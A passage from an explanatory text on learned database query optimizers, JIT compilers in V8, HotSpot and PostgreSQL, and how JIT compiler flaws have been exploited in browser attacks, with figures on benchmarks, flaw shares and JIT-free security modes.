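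A year later, six of Neo's eight creators wrote in *Bao* (Marcus, Negi and colleagues, 2020) that learned optimizers, including some of their own, needed too much training and coped badly with changes in the data or the queries. Such optimizers could also improve average performance while making a few queries 100 times slower.

Their new system, Bao, has much less freedom. It keeps the database's existing optimizer and gives it a set of hints, such as avoiding hash joins. No single hint suits every query. In PostgreSQL, forbidding nested-loop joins made one benchmark query three times faster and another almost 50 times slower, because a complete ban also rules out the fast ones that use an index. Leis and colleagues had forbidden only nested loops without an index, which slowed nothing down.

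For each query, Bao uses the existing optimizer to generate one plan per set of hints. A neural network predicts how long each plan will take, and Bao runs one of them and adds its running time to the training data. Because Bao learns from running times, it can correct for a bad cost formula as well as bad row-count estimates.

Bao chooses plans by *Thompson sampling*, which picks each option about as often as that option seems likely to be the best. If Bao always ran the plan with the best prediction, it would have a version of LEO's problem, because it would learn only about plans that already looked good. Suppose Bao has run plan A many times and it reliably takes 10 seconds. Bao has rarely run plans like B, and predicts that B will take 12 seconds, with a standard deviation of 4. It draws a random value from the range of plausible times for B and runs B if the value is below 10, which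 happens about 31 percent of the time. As Bao runs more plans like B, the range narrows. If the standard deviation falls to 0.5 and the prediction is still 12 seconds, Bao will almost never choose B.

LEO tries unfamiliar plans by accident, because their estimates are too low. Bao tries them on purpose and less often as it learns more. Its objective is to minimize

(time of the chosen plan − time of the best plan available)²

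The difference inside the parentheses is called *regret*. Squaring it makes one 10-second mistake count as much as a hundred 1-second mistakes, which discourages rare, large mistakes.

After about an hour of training, Bao outperformed both an open-source optimizer and a commercial one. After a few hours, it could also speed up the slowest queries by orders of magnitude. Marcus and colleagues also tried letting it combine parts of plans made under different hints. This could multiply the number of choices by 1,024 for a query with ten tables, and they could not get the model to converge on good ones.

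### Learning during the query

Neo and Bao use past queries to plan the next one. *SkinnerDB* (Trummer, Wang and colleagues, 2019) instead learns while a query is running, and starts from scratch with the next. It uses no stored statistics or cost formula. It divides the work into tens of thousands of time slices per second. In each slice, it tries a join order, measures how much of the data it got through, and saves its place so that the work is not lost.

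To pick an order, SkinnerDB chooses one table at a time. At each point it takes the table with the highest value of

*r* + *w* × √(log *V* / *v*)

Here *r* is the average progress after choosing that table, *v* is the number of times SkinnerDB has chosen the table at this point, and *V* is the number of times SkinnerDB has reached this point. The first term favors tables that have worked well, the second favors tables that SkinnerDB has rarely tried, and *w* sets the balance between them.

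This method has a mathematical limit on regret. For queries that run long enough, and under some simplifying assumptions, the expected running time is at most *m* times that of the best join order, where *m* is the number of tables. A ten-table query should therefore take no more than about ten times as long as necessary. An ordinary optimizer with misleading statistics has no such limit, and its worst slowdown can grow exponentially with the number of tables.

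In practice SkinnerDB did much better than its guarantee. The table gives the time each system took on the Join Order Benchmark. MonetDB is an open-source database for analyzing large amounts of data.

| System | All queries, one thread | Slowest query, one thread | All queries, many threads | Slowest query, many threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkinnerDB | 183 s | 9 s | 135 s | 7 s |
| PostgreSQL | 726 s | 59 s | – | – |
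| MonetDB | 986 s | 409 s | 105 s | 26 s |

Learning during the query added almost no time to SkinnerDB's run on one thread, which would have taken 180 seconds with the best possible join orders. When it picked join orders at random, it took 2,268 seconds. MonetDB was faster on most queries, but it spent most of its time on two with very bad join orders. With many threads, MonetDB was faster overall, partly because SkinnerDB could not yet run its joins in parallel. When Trummer and colleagues gave MonetDB the join orders that SkinnerDB had found, its total fell from 105 seconds to 53.

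SkinnerDB needs software built for switching between join orders. A hybrid version ran on PostgreSQL and divided its time between PostgreSQL's own plans and learned ones. It took 2,658 seconds, more than three times as long as PostgreSQL alone. The hybrid is guaranteed never to take more than five times as long as the original optimizer's plan, but it is not guaranteed to be faster.

### Microsoft's cautious version

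Microsoft adapted Bao's approach for its big-data system, SCOPE, in a tool called QOAdvisor, which recommends hints about the rules that SCOPE's optimizer should use. Tian reports that its developers had to make several practical adjustments. QOAdvisor changes plans in small steps, uses a learning method similar to Bao's to limit the resources used by experiments, and screens out changes that are likely to slow a job down with a separate validation model.

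Leis and colleagues say the gains in production were limited. Microsoft cited noisy and expensive measurements among the difficulties. A job's running time depends on what else the machines are doing, so the same plan can take different times on different days. If the standard deviation is 20 percent of the average, engineers would need to run each plan about 250 times to tell reliably that a new plan is 5 percent faster. They could detect a 50 percent improvement after two or three runs of each plan, but a mature optimizer probably leaves few improvements that large to find.

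Noise also makes useless changes look good. With the same 20 percent variation, a change that has no effect will appear to save at least 20 percent in about a quarter of single comparisons. Developers who adopted every change that did well in one trial would adopt many that have no effect, which is why a second check matters.

Changing plans in small steps probably limited the gains as well. If a plan needs two changes to become faster and the first alone makes it slower, a system that makes one change at a time and rejects slowdowns will never reach the second.

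### Why a better average is not enough

A learned optimizer may be unacceptable to a database's users even if it saves a lot of time overall. Suppose a company runs 100 queries. One produces a nightly report and takes 1,000 seconds, and the other 99 load web pages and take 1 second each. A learned optimizer cuts the report to 500 seconds but slows five page queries to 20 seconds each.

| | Old optimizer | Learned optimizer |
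|---|---|---|
| Nightly report | 1,000 s | 500 s |
| 94 page queries | 94 s | 94 s |
| Other 5 page queries | 5 s | 100 s |
| Total | 1,099 s | 694 s |

The total falls by 37 percent. Few people will notice that the overnight report is ready eight minutes earlier, but visitors will quickly complain about pages that take 20 seconds to load. With the 10-second limit that Samokhvalov recommends, those five pages would not load at all.

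A query that slows down after a change meant as an improvement is called a *regression*. Existing customers have more to lose from regressions than a benchmark suggests, because they have spent years rewriting or removing queries that their database handles badly, as Clerk and Neon did after their outages. The old optimizer works well enough for most of the queries that remain, so a new one could be better on a fresh collection of queries and still disappoint these customers.

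Trummer and colleagues similarly write that, in their own field, people choosing between two methods with the same average typically prefer the one whose overhead is bounded in every case. Most of the systems here reflect this preference in some way. LEO has an off switch, Bao penalizes large mistakes heavily, SkinnerDB limits regret, and QOAdvisor has a validation model. SQL Server's automatic plan pinning tries to undo regressions after they happen.

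Tian gives other reasons for the industry's hesitation. Production databases are far more complex than research prototypes, engineers must be able to explain and debug a bad plan, and training and running the models is expensive. Companies have mostly added machine learning to their existing optimizers rather than replacing them with learned models. Tian compares the first approach to fitting a pacemaker and the second to a heart transplant.

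### What companies use now

In 2025, Leis and colleagues concluded that industry had not yet widely adopted learned methods. That is still true of systems like Neo, but companies have put several narrower kinds of learning into their products.

SQL Server has a feature that closely resembles LEO. According to Microsoft's *Cardinality Estimation Feedback in SQL Server 2022* (2022), row estimates depend on statistics and on assumptions about the data, and the feature changes the assumptions. When a query runs repeatedly and its row estimates are wrong, SQL Server can treat the query's conditions as independent, partly related or fully related. In the earlier search for Honda Accords, assuming independence gives an estimate of 500 cars, while assuming a full relationship gives the correct 10,000. Because there are only three options, a bad correction is easier to find and undo than a change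 in a neural network's weights.

SQL Server also learns how many processors to use for a repeated query. In the June 2026 version of the review, Tian adds examples from other companies. Google's BigQuery uses records of earlier runs to choose among certain changes to a plan, such as which table in a hash join to load into memory. Amazon's Redshift selects which query results to store for reuse, and Databricks uses machine learning to decide how to collect and maintain table statistics. Tian gives no performance figures for these features, so the examples show that companies are willing to use learning, but not how much it helps.

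Language models have had less success. Tian calls their use in the core of query optimization "experimental at best", because an optimizer has to be fast, predictable and always correct. Speed is a serious obstacle because many queries finish in milliseconds, before a large model could reply. Correctness should be easier to ensure than speed. If the model only suggests a join order or a set of hints, the database can build the plan from its usual rules and reject any suggestion that doesn't fit.

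A slow model could be useful for a query that runs millions of times, because it would need to find a good plan only once. Databricks published an experiment with language-model agents on join ordering in April 2026, according to sysdesign-wiki, an online collection of notes on system design. Databricks pointed out that estimating the size of an intermediate result is, in general, "as difficult as executing the query itself". An agent that can run trial queries could measure those sizes instead of guessing them, but the trials would take computing time.

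### New risks and an old guarantee

A fixed optimizer picks a slower plan only when its estimates are wrong, but an optimizer that explores will sometimes run a plan with a longer estimated running time while a real user may be waiting for the result. Companies can reduce these delays by experimenting on copies of the data, which requires extra machines, or by stopping trials early, which means they learn less from each one.

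What an optimizer has learned can also become outdated. In the LEO example, the statistics imply that 25 percent of products cost less than $100, and a correction factor of 2.4 raises this to the true figure of 60 percent. If refreshed statistics then give 60 percent, the old factor would raise the estimate to an impossible 144 percent. Stillger and colleagues wrote that any update to the statistics should also update the corrections. A neural network has no single factor to adjust, so engineers usually have to retrain it.

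Neural networks are also harder to debug. Dalibo could explain its customer's 89-second query by comparing two plans and finding the estimate that had changed. A network like Neo's predicts a running time without showing which assumption was wrong. Bao is easier to repair, because an engineer can see which hints it chose and forbid them for that query, even without knowing why it chose them.

A learning optimizer also affects the data it will learn from later. It gets results only for the plans it runs, and each plan changes which parts of the database are in memory when the next query arrives. Marcus and colleagues acknowledge the effect on memory but expect it to be brief when queries read large amounts of data. Bao scores each plan only by its performance on the current query, so its training does not reward slowing one query down to prepare the memory for another. A system trained to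 minimize total time over a day could learn to do that.

Neo and Bao do not change which rows a query should return. Neo can build a plan that no human would choose, but the database still executes it with the usual operations and rules. Bao's hints only narrow the existing optimizer's choices. If those rules and operations are correct, a bad learned choice can waste time and computing resources but cannot produce a wrong answer.

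SkinnerDB combines rows found under different join orders, so it needs an extra argument that its results are correct. Without careful bookkeeping, it could return the same row twice or skip one when it switches orders. It labels each result with the positions of the original rows and keeps only one result per label. Trummer and colleagues proved that this method returns every correct row exactly once, though a programming error could still cause wrong results.

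## Just-in-time compilers

A *just-in-time* (JIT) compiler turns parts of a running program into machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out directly. Learned query optimizers are still rare outside research, but every major web browser contains a JIT compiler that records how programs behave and uses the records to speed them up. Two of the most widely used JIT compilers are in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome, and HotSpot, which runs Java.

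An ordinary compiler translates a whole program before anyone runs it. This works well for languages such as C, where the programmer states which variables hold numbers. In JavaScript, "x + y" can add two numbers, join two pieces of text, or run arbitrary code if x or y is a more complicated object. Machine code that covers every case is slow, and the source code rarely shows which cases will occur. A JIT compiler works while the program runs, so it can observe which values occur before translating the code.

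### From interpreter to machine code

V8 first translates JavaScript into bytecode, a compact list of simple instructions. An interpreter called Ignition carries these out one at a time. It can start at once but is slow. Meanwhile, V8 counts how often each function runs and records the types of the values it handles. Functions that run often then pass through as many as three compilers, or tiers. v8pedia's *Overview*, an unofficial guide, compares them.

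| Tier | Time to compile | Speed of the result | Relies on recorded types? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition | almost none | slowest | no, but it records them |
| Sparkplug | very short | fast | no |
| Maglev | short | faster | yes, lightly |
| TurboFan | long | fastest | yes, heavily |

Until 2021, V8 had only Ignition and TurboFan. According to V8's *Maglev*, the engine's developers added the Maglev compiler in Chrome 117 to produce "good enough code, fast enough". Intel reports that a function moves from Sparkplug to Maglev after 500 calls and to TurboFan after 6,000. If the recorded types change before the function reaches 500 calls, the count resets to zero.

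HotSpot is similar. It has an interpreter and two compilers, C1 and C2, which Schiavio, Bulej and Binder (2026) describe in *Misleading Microbenchmarks on the Java Virtual Machines*. C1 works quickly and applies few optimizations, while C2 takes longer and produces much faster code. HotSpot also records how often the program takes each side of a branch, such as an "if" statement.

### One function, from numbers to text

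Suppose a web page uses a function, add(x, y), that returns x + y. Meurer, who led V8's optimization work, traced such a function through Ignition and TurboFan. With a piece of text added at the end, the sequence is as follows:

1. The page calls add(1, 2). Ignition returns 3 and records that the inputs and the result were all small integers.
2. After many similar calls, TurboFan compiles a version of the function for small integers only.
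3. The compiled code begins with *guards*, quick checks that its assumptions still hold. V8 stores small integers with a 0 in the last bit and everything else with a 1, so each guard has to test only one bit. A further guard catches sums that are too large.
4. The page calls add(3, 4). Both inputs pass, and the processor adds them in a few instructions.
5. The page calls add("3", 4). The text fails its guard, so V8 abandons the compiled code and returns to Ignition, just before the addition. This is *deoptimization*. Ignition joins the two values and returns "34", as the rules of JavaScript require.
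6. Ignition records that this addition can receive anything. If the function keeps running often, TurboFan compiles a slower version that handles both numbers and text.

Returning to the interpreter partway through a function is difficult because the function may already have changed a variable or sent a message, so V8 can't start it again. Instead, V8 copies the current values out of the processor and arranges them the way the slower code expects. If the compiler merged several functions into one, V8 also has to separate them. In one example in V8's *Speculative Optimizations for WebAssembly using Deopts and Inlining*, the whole process took 0.082 milliseconds.

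Instead of deoptimizing, the compiled code could contain a slow path for unexpected values. But the compiler would then have to assume that the slow path might change almost anything, which rules out many optimizations of the code that follows. V8's developers timed a small program that makes 200 million calls to the same function. The program took 675 milliseconds without speculation, 180 with a guarded fast path and a slow path, and 90 with a guarded fast path and deoptimization. On larger programs the gains were between 1 and 8 percent.

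Guards cover only assumptions that the compiled code can check itself. Sometimes another part of the program breaks an assumption, for instance by redefining a function. According to V8's documentation, the engine then marks the code that relied on that assumption as invalid and exits that code the next time execution returns to it.

These methods come from Self, an experimental language of the 1980s and 1990s. In Self, even adding two numbers means sending a message to an object whose type may be unknown until the program runs, so a simple compiler produces very slow code. Urs Hölzle and other researchers recorded the types that occurred as programs ran and compiled fast code for them. They developed deoptimization so that a programmer who paused optimized code while debugging could see the program as written. The wingolog post *on-stack replacement in v8* (2011) connects V8's method of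 replacing a function's code while it runs to Hölzle's work.

*Correctness of Speculative Optimizations with Dynamic Deoptimization* (Flückiger, Scherer and colleagues, 2018) proves that several standard optimizations still give correct results when combined with assumptions and deoptimization. A real compiler that uses this method can still contain mistakes. In September 2024, Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, switched off the Maglev compiler after crashes and "unexpected JS behaviors", according to the changelog quoted in shokai's *Maglev*. JavaScript results don't come with certificates that show they are correct, so a user may not notice a wrong one. Attackers can also exploit some compiler bugs.

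### When compiling pays

Suppose a call takes 1 microsecond in the interpreter and 0.1 microseconds once compiled, and compiling takes 9 milliseconds, or 9,000 microseconds. Each compiled call saves 0.9 microseconds, so compiling pays for itself after

9,000 / 0.9 = 10,000 calls

The engine has to predict whether those calls will come, which may depend on what a user clicks next. One simple policy is to interpret the first 10,000 calls and compile only if another call comes. The table compares this policy with two fixed ones.

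| Total calls | Always interpret | Compile at once | Compile after 10,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 ms | 9 ms | 0.1 ms |
| 10,001 | 10 ms | 10 ms | 19 ms |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 ms | 109 ms | 118 ms |

Waiting to compile a function never takes more than 1.9 times as long as the better of the two fixed policies, always interpreting it or compiling it at once. The worst case is a program that stops calling the function right after the engine compiles it. Compiling at once has no such limit, and takes about 9,000 times as long as interpreting if the program calls the function only once.

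Engines have several tiers because a compiler that runs faster needs fewer calls to make up for the time spent compiling. If compiling a function takes 0.1 milliseconds and cuts each call from 1 microsecond to 0.5, the time is recovered after 200 calls. *A Lightweight Method for Generating Multi-Tier JIT Compilation Virtual Machine* (2025) describes adding a fast first compiler to a system that had only one compiler, which shortened the time programs took to warm up.

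The calculation also holds only if the compiled code stays valid. An engine that compiles add after ten calls with integers may have to discard the compiled code if the eleventh call passes text. Waiting longer gives the engine a fuller record of types, so the code it compiles is more likely to stay valid. V8 delays compilation in this way by restarting its count of calls when the types change.

An engine can also use records from earlier sessions. Intel's engineers tried having V8 compile a function with Sparkplug on its first call if Sparkplug had compiled it in a previous run. Scores on Speedometer 2, a browser benchmark, rose by 2 percent.

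### Programs that never settle

*Warmup* is the slow period before the engine has compiled a program's important functions. Developers traditionally assume that the program then runs at a steady top speed, so they discard the first few measurements when they test performance. *Virtual Machine Warmup Blows Hot and Cold* (Barrett, Bolz-Tereick and colleagues, 2016; final version 2017) tested this assumption under conditions that should have favored it.

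They chose six small programs that engine developers had long used as optimization targets. They ran these on seven engines, including V8 and HotSpot, and also ran ordinary compiled C versions. For each combination of program and engine, they started 30 fresh processes on each of up to three machines, and each process repeated the program 2,000 times. Before every process, their test software rebooted the machine, switched off its network connections and waited for it to return to its normal temperature.

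Barrett and colleagues then used a statistical method to look for points where the running time shifted. They counted a process as steady if its speed did not change meaningfully during the last 500 repetitions. Some steady processes still failed the test because they had run faster earlier.

| Behavior of a process | First Linux machine | Second Linux machine | OpenBSD machine |
|---|---|---|---|
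| Same speed throughout | 26.4% | 20.9% | 34.0% |
| Became faster, then steady | 48.3% | 51.5% | 52.1% |
| Became slower, then steady | 16.7% | 17.9% | 11.1% |
| Never steady | 8.7% | 9.6% | 2.8% |

At most 43.5 percent of the combinations of engine and program reached a steady top speed in all 30 processes. On the OpenBSD machine, which could not run all the engines, the figure was 30 percent. The test is strict, because a single bad process disqualifies a combination. But about a quarter of the processes on the Linux machines also slowed down or never settled, and none of the seven engines passed the test on every program.

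Barrett and colleagues expected compilation or garbage collection, which clears unused memory, to explain the failures. They recorded when each happened in HotSpot and in PyPy, an engine for Python. One program slowed down right after two compilations, but many other changes in speed had no visible cause. Engines that took longer to warm up ended up no faster, and if anything slower. Barrett and colleagues suspect that developers have tuned their engines' rules too closely to a few small benchmarks.

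In *Towards effective assessment of steady state performance in Java software*, Traini, Cortellessa and colleagues (2022) tested 586 benchmarks from 30 Java projects. They ran each benchmark in ten fresh processes for at least five minutes each, which took 93 days of computing in all. About 11 percent of the processes never reached a steady speed, and 43.5 percent of the benchmarks had at least one such process. This percentage matches the earlier figure by coincidence, but it is a rate of failure, and a process that slowed down and then held a steady speed did not count as a failure.

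Every benchmark settled in at least one of its ten processes, and most of the affected ones had only one process that failed to settle. But the failures were spread unevenly. If every process had had the same 11 percent chance of failing to settle, about 68 percent of the benchmarks would have been affected. The actual share was 80 percent in one project and 5 percent in another.

More recent work confirms that warmup is hard to measure. Schiavio and colleagues used a 2025 version of HotSpot to compare two methods of computing a hash, a number that summarizes a piece of data. The more elaborate method, written for short inputs, looked faster when each test used inputs of a single length, because only one branch of the code ran and HotSpot specialized for it. With inputs of varied lengths, as in a real program, it was slower than the simple method.

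A test can mislead even after the speed has settled, because the settled speed depends on what the engine processed earlier. Short tests are also hard to interpret. In *Direct-Operable SIMD Bit-Slicing* (2026), a Java program for filtering data spent 200 to 500 milliseconds on compilation during its first query and seemed steady within about 6 seconds. But Barrett and colleagues saw some programs change speed after hundreds of repetitions, which a 6-second test could miss.

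Researchers now use algorithm selection to find where warmup ends. *Towards Automated Recommendation of Steady-State Detection Algorithms for Software Performance Benchmarks* (Beseda, Cortellessa and colleagues, 2026) compares two detection methods on 407 series of measurements in which people had marked the start of the steady period. One method came closer to the marked point on 255 series and the other on 152. A selector trained to choose between them picked the closer method 73 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for always using the more successful method. As with SATzilla, the share of correct choices doesn't show how much less accurate the wrong choices were.

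### Optimizing in circles

If V8 kept no record after each deoptimization that add had received text, it would compile add for integers again and discard the code the next time text arrived. Suppose text arrives after every 2,000 compiled calls. With the earlier figures, each round saves 1.8 milliseconds and adds 9, so the function would run faster if V8 never compiled it.

V8 prevents this by letting its record of types widen but never narrow. For numbers, the record can go from small integers to all numbers, then to numbers and a few special values such as "true", and finally to anything. Meurer explains that if the record could narrow, the engine could spend its time optimizing and deoptimizing instead of running the program. With these four levels, unexpected types can force V8 to discard the code for an addition at most three times. V8 uses a similar rule when it merges functions in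 WebAssembly, a compact format for programs on the web. It records up to four different functions called from one place, and if a fifth appears, it stops specializing that call.

A just-in-time compiler can still loop between optimizing and deoptimizing the same code. In 2018, a programmer writing a Nintendo emulator in JavaScript found V8 doing this to the same critical functions "over and over" (Dondich (2018), in *trying to understand v8's opt/deopt strategy, is this behavior normal?*). Judging by the log entry for one of them, "tick", V8 seems to have had too little information about types at one point in the code.

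*Deoptimization Cycle Patterns*, part of the manual for another engine, GraalVM, shows how an engine developer can create such a loop by accident. In one example, the compiled code assumes that an input will have the same value as last time. Each new value causes a deoptimization, and the engine then recompiles the code for that value. If the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and so on, this never ends. The manual recommends remembering only one value and switching to general code the first time it changes.

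As a backstop, an engine can count how many times it has optimized a function and stop after too many attempts. *What causes a function to be "optimized too many times"?* (kg, 2012) includes a log in which V8 compiled a small drawing function repeatedly and then stopped optimizing it, which ended the loop but left the function slow. The lines shown contain no deoptimizations, so the cause may have been different from the emulator's. *v8 bailout reasons*, a set of notes collected by vhf, quotes a V8 engineer who said that the "optimized too many times" message very often meant a bug in V8, where an optimization was "too optimistic".

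Since version 25, GraalVM has checked for recompilation loops once it has compiled the same code 15 times. This check can raise a false alarm, because some code settles after 20 attempts. A separate setting, listed in GraalVM's changelog, stops GraalVM from compiling the same code after 100 attempts by default.

Engines also limit how much memory compiled code uses. HotSpot keeps compiled code in an area with a fixed maximum size, usually 240 megabytes, and may stop compiling if it fills up. V8 never merges large functions into the functions that call them, and it limits how much code it can merge into any one function. These limits save memory and compilation time.

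However, a limit on size doesn't guarantee a limit on time. In *Process stuck in `Run<EscapeAnalysisPhase>()`* (Lemo, 2022), a V8 user reported that one step in optimizing a fairly small function took 250 seconds. V8 was compiling in the background, so the program could continue, but the compiler was meanwhile using processor time without producing optimized code. The user had an old version of V8, and a developer suggested trying a newer one.

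### PostgreSQL's cost threshold

PostgreSQL also has a JIT compiler, which can produce machine code for the repetitive parts of a query, such as a condition that the database checks for every row. V8 can count a function's past calls before deciding whether to compile it, but PostgreSQL decides before the query starts. PlanetScale notes that PostgreSQL also repeats the compilation every time the query runs.

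PostgreSQL's manual page *When to JIT?* explains that the database uses just-in-time compilation when the planner's estimated cost for the whole query exceeds a threshold, set at 100,000 by default. Above 500,000, it also applies slower, more thorough optimizations.

If compiling takes 100 milliseconds and cuts the rest of the query's running time by 20 percent, it saves time only if the query would otherwise take more than 500 milliseconds. PostgreSQL's rule uses estimated cost as a stand-in for running time, so errors in the cardinality estimates affect the decision to compile. In Dalibo's case, the good plan had an estimated cost of about 544,000 but finished in under a millisecond. An estimate that high is enough to trigger even the slower optimizations, which could only have delayed the result.

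The rule also leaves out how long compiling will take. *jit* (Vondra, 2026), the note that accompanied a recent change to the default, says the developers have no reliable estimate of this. It also describes a "performance cliff", where a few new rows in a table raise a query's estimated cost just above the threshold. Adding the 100-millisecond compilation to a query that normally takes 5 milliseconds would make it take about 20 times as long, even though its plan had not changed.

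PostgreSQL's developers have changed the default JIT setting more than once. Before version 11 came out in 2018, Freund argued in *Defaulting to jit=on/off for v11* that switching JIT on for everyone would expose bugs sooner. The developers decided it wasn't "quite mature enough" and released version 11 with JIT off (Lane, 2018, *In v11, disable JIT by default*). They left it on in the development version, so it was on by default from version 12.

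In April 2026 the developers turned JIT off by default again, and it remains off in PostgreSQL 19, the current version. In their note on the change, they cited the weak cost rule and added that most large installations, including those of the biggest cloud companies, had already disabled JIT. It can still speed up long analytical queries, and administrators can turn it on for them.

One developer worried that turning JIT off by default would slow improvement of the compiler. Taveira (2026), in *Change default of jit to off*, compared this concern to an old argument against planner hints, that users who can work around a bad plan are less likely to report it. The concern has some merit, but JIT had been on by default for more than six years, and the developers still had no good estimate of compilation time. They may turn it on again if they can make compilation faster or better predict how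 long it will take.

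## Security failures in browser compilers

If a browser compiles a function incorrectly, a web page may be able to take over part of the browser, whereas compiling it too early only wastes a little time.

Compiled code is fast partly because the compiler leaves out checks. Suppose a page stores 100 numbers in an array. The computer keeps them side by side in memory, so a request for the 101st would read whatever lies beyond the end. JavaScript engines therefore compare each position with the array's length before reading. If the program has just made the same comparison, the compiler can remove the engine's check without changing the result.

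But the array may change between the program's comparison and the read. *JS Engine Security in 2025* (Groß, 2025) gives a simplified example from Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws. A function checks a position against the array's length, converts another value to a number, and then reads the array at that position. In JavaScript, the conversion can run code that the page supplies, which can shorten the array. If the compiler doesn't account for this and removes the engine's check, the function reads memory that is no longer part of the array. The same kind of mistake can let a page write to memory it shouldn't, which may allow an attacker to run their own instructions.

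This particular mistake has nearly disappeared, according to V8's developers, and newer flaws often involve several parts of the browser at once. Groß describes one that V8's team found. JavaScript can represent positive numbers as small as about 5 × 10<sup>−324</sup>. To process sound faster, the browser's audio software set the processor to treat such tiny numbers as zero. JavaScript that pages supplied for processing sound ran under the same setting. The optimizing compiler still assumed that the tiny numbers were not zero, so it miscalculated which values a later expression could take. Rounding to zero is reasonable for sound, and the compiler's assumption follows the rules of JavaScript, but together they created a flaw that attackers could have exploited. The problem affected several browsers, including Safari.

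Databases can reorder joins safely because their rules hold for any tables, but many of a JIT compiler's rules are safe only if the compiler has correctly worked out some fact about the program, such as the range of a variable. Removing a check that cannot fail is always safe, but the compiler may misidentify those checks. The correctness proof by Flückiger and colleagues does not cover a real compiler that gets such a fact wrong.

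### When the attacker writes the program

Anyone with a website can supply the program that a browser's compiler translates, whereas attackers can usually send an application only data. The page also determines how often each function runs and with what types of values, so an attacker has a lot of control over what V8 compiles and what it assumes. (Attackers can steer programs that choose among language models in a similar way.) An attacker can search for the exact code that triggers a rare compiler mistake, which an ordinary page might never do.

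Spies have used such mistakes against iPhone owners. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a set of attacks that commercial surveillance companies and suspected state-backed groups have used since at least November 2025 against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. In Ukraine, the attackers planted their code on websites they had broken into. One of the spyware programs they installed collected messages, photos, location history and cryptocurrency wallets.

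The attackers first exploited one of two flaws in the JIT compiler of Safari's JavaScript engine. In one, according to STAR Labs, the compiler left out a step that updates the garbage collector's record of which memory is in use. The collector could then free memory that the program still needed. Either flaw gave the attackers control only of the restricted process that displays web pages, and they needed four more flaws to take over the phone. Apple has since fixed all of them.

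The compiler applied its usual rules to code written to defeat them. The goal of spying came from the people who wrote that code, not from the compiler. This differs from the danger Bostrom described, which comes from the software's own search for a plan. The failure was also worse than those Karnofsky expected from tools, such as ranking the wrong option first. The compiler was supposed to make each program faster without changing its meaning, and it failed to do so, which means the optimization was not benign.

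### How many flaws involve the compiler

Microsoft's Edge browser also uses V8. In 2021, Edge's vulnerability research team found that roughly 45 percent of the publicly catalogued V8 flaws since 2019 involved the JIT compiler, according to Windows Central's *Your browser might be secure*. Malwarebytes' *Edge’s Super Duper Secure Mode benchmarked* (2021) adds that more than half of the exploits used in real attacks on Chrome abused JIT bugs. (An exploit is a working attack on a flaw.)

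Google's more recent figures are similar. They come from V8's developers, from Groß, and from Google's *Advancing Protection in Chrome on Android*.

| Source | What it counts | Share involving JIT compilers |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Central, quoting Microsoft | Catalogued V8 flaws since 2019 | About 45% |
| V8 | V8 flaws found and exploited | Roughly half |
| Google | Patched V8 flaws with known exploitation | About half, counting only optimizing compilers |
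| Groß | V8 flaws known to be exploitable, including those from hacking contests | About half |

These shares apply to flaws in V8, not to all attacks on Chrome. V8's developers report that 60 percent of the Chrome exploits caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 began with a V8 flaw. If half of those flaws were in a compiler, about 30 percent of the exploits began with a compiler flaw. This is well below Microsoft's earlier figure, although the two cover different periods.

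Switching off the compilers would not necessarily prevent that share of attacks, either. If an attacker knows of ten usable flaws, five of them in the compilers, switching the compilers off still leaves five, and the attacker needs only one. Groß also argues that halving the number of bugs does not halve the number of exploits.

All these figures predate a surge in flaws found with AI. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs fixed in one Firefox release.

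In one flaw that Mozilla found with AI, an incorrect comparison could cause the JIT compiler to wrongly remove the code that sets the starting values of an object the program was still using. Researchers inside and outside Mozilla had already tested this part of Firefox extensively with *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. Neither Google nor Mozilla says how many of the new bugs are in a JIT compiler, so the share could now be higher or lower than half.

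### Browsing without the compiler

In August 2021, Microsoft began testing a version of Edge that ran JavaScript without the JIT compiler (Norman 2021, *Super Duper Secure Mode*).

Switching off the compiler can also make other flaws harder to exploit. A JIT compiler needs memory where it can write new instructions and then run them. Without the compiler, the operating system can forbid memory from being used this way, so an attacker who gets in through another flaw has more trouble adding instructions. Microsoft says Edge then turns on a protection of this kind, called Arbitrary Code Guard, and hardware protection for the part of memory that tracks function calls.

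Edge scored 58 percent worse on the Speedometer 2.0 benchmark without the compiler, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft Edge browser is getting a "Super-Duper Secure Mode" experiment*. At that score, the same work takes about 2.4 times as long. But most of Microsoft's tests showed no change, and users rarely noticed a difference in daily browsing. This is plausible because much of the code on a web page runs too briefly for compiling it to save time. Power use rose by 11.4 percent in some tests, while efficiency improved by 15 percent in others.

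According to PortSwigger, 84 percent of the people who turned the mode on never turned it off. They had volunteered for a security experiment, so they may have been unusually patient. WebAssembly did not work in the mode at first. Microsoft later added an interpreter, but Barré found in *Improving WASM Performance in Microsoft Edge by Disabling Enhanced Security* that WebAssembly programs sometimes ran 5 to 10 times slower than in other browsers. The feature, now called enhanced security mode, is still optional, and users can exempt individual sites.

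Groß estimates that running without JIT compilers reduces performance by 5 to 90 percent. A program that loses 90 percent of its speed takes ten times as long to run.

Android's Advanced Protection, a setting for people such as journalists and elected officials, disables V8's optimizing compilers in Chrome but leaves the simpler ones on. Other users can do the same for some or all sites. Groß found that the simpler compilers are rarely the source of V8's exploitable flaws. One of them, Sparkplug, doesn't rely on recorded types. The danger therefore seems to come more from the assumptions that make the code fast than from producing machine code while a program runs. But the simpler compilers also contain less code, which probably explains part of the difference.

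People at high risk can also use Apple's Lockdown Mode, introduced in 2022. It disables JIT compilation except on sites the user has chosen to trust, according to the launch announcement that Schneier quotes in *Apple’s Lockdown Mode*. In March 2026, Apple knew of no successful attack by commercial spyware on a device in this mode, heise online's *Apple* reports.

That record is encouraging, but it includes only attacks that someone detected and Apple heard about. Lockdown Mode also blocks other features, including most types of message attachments and some incoming calls. SC Media reports that the security researcher Patrick Wardle credits its success to this general reduction in what attackers can reach. The DarkSword attacks are better evidence about the compiler itself. Both of the flaws that let attackers in were in Safari's JIT compiler, so switching it off should have closed both routes.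 Google's threat researchers recommend Lockdown Mode for people who cannot update their phones.

### Limiting what a mistake can damage

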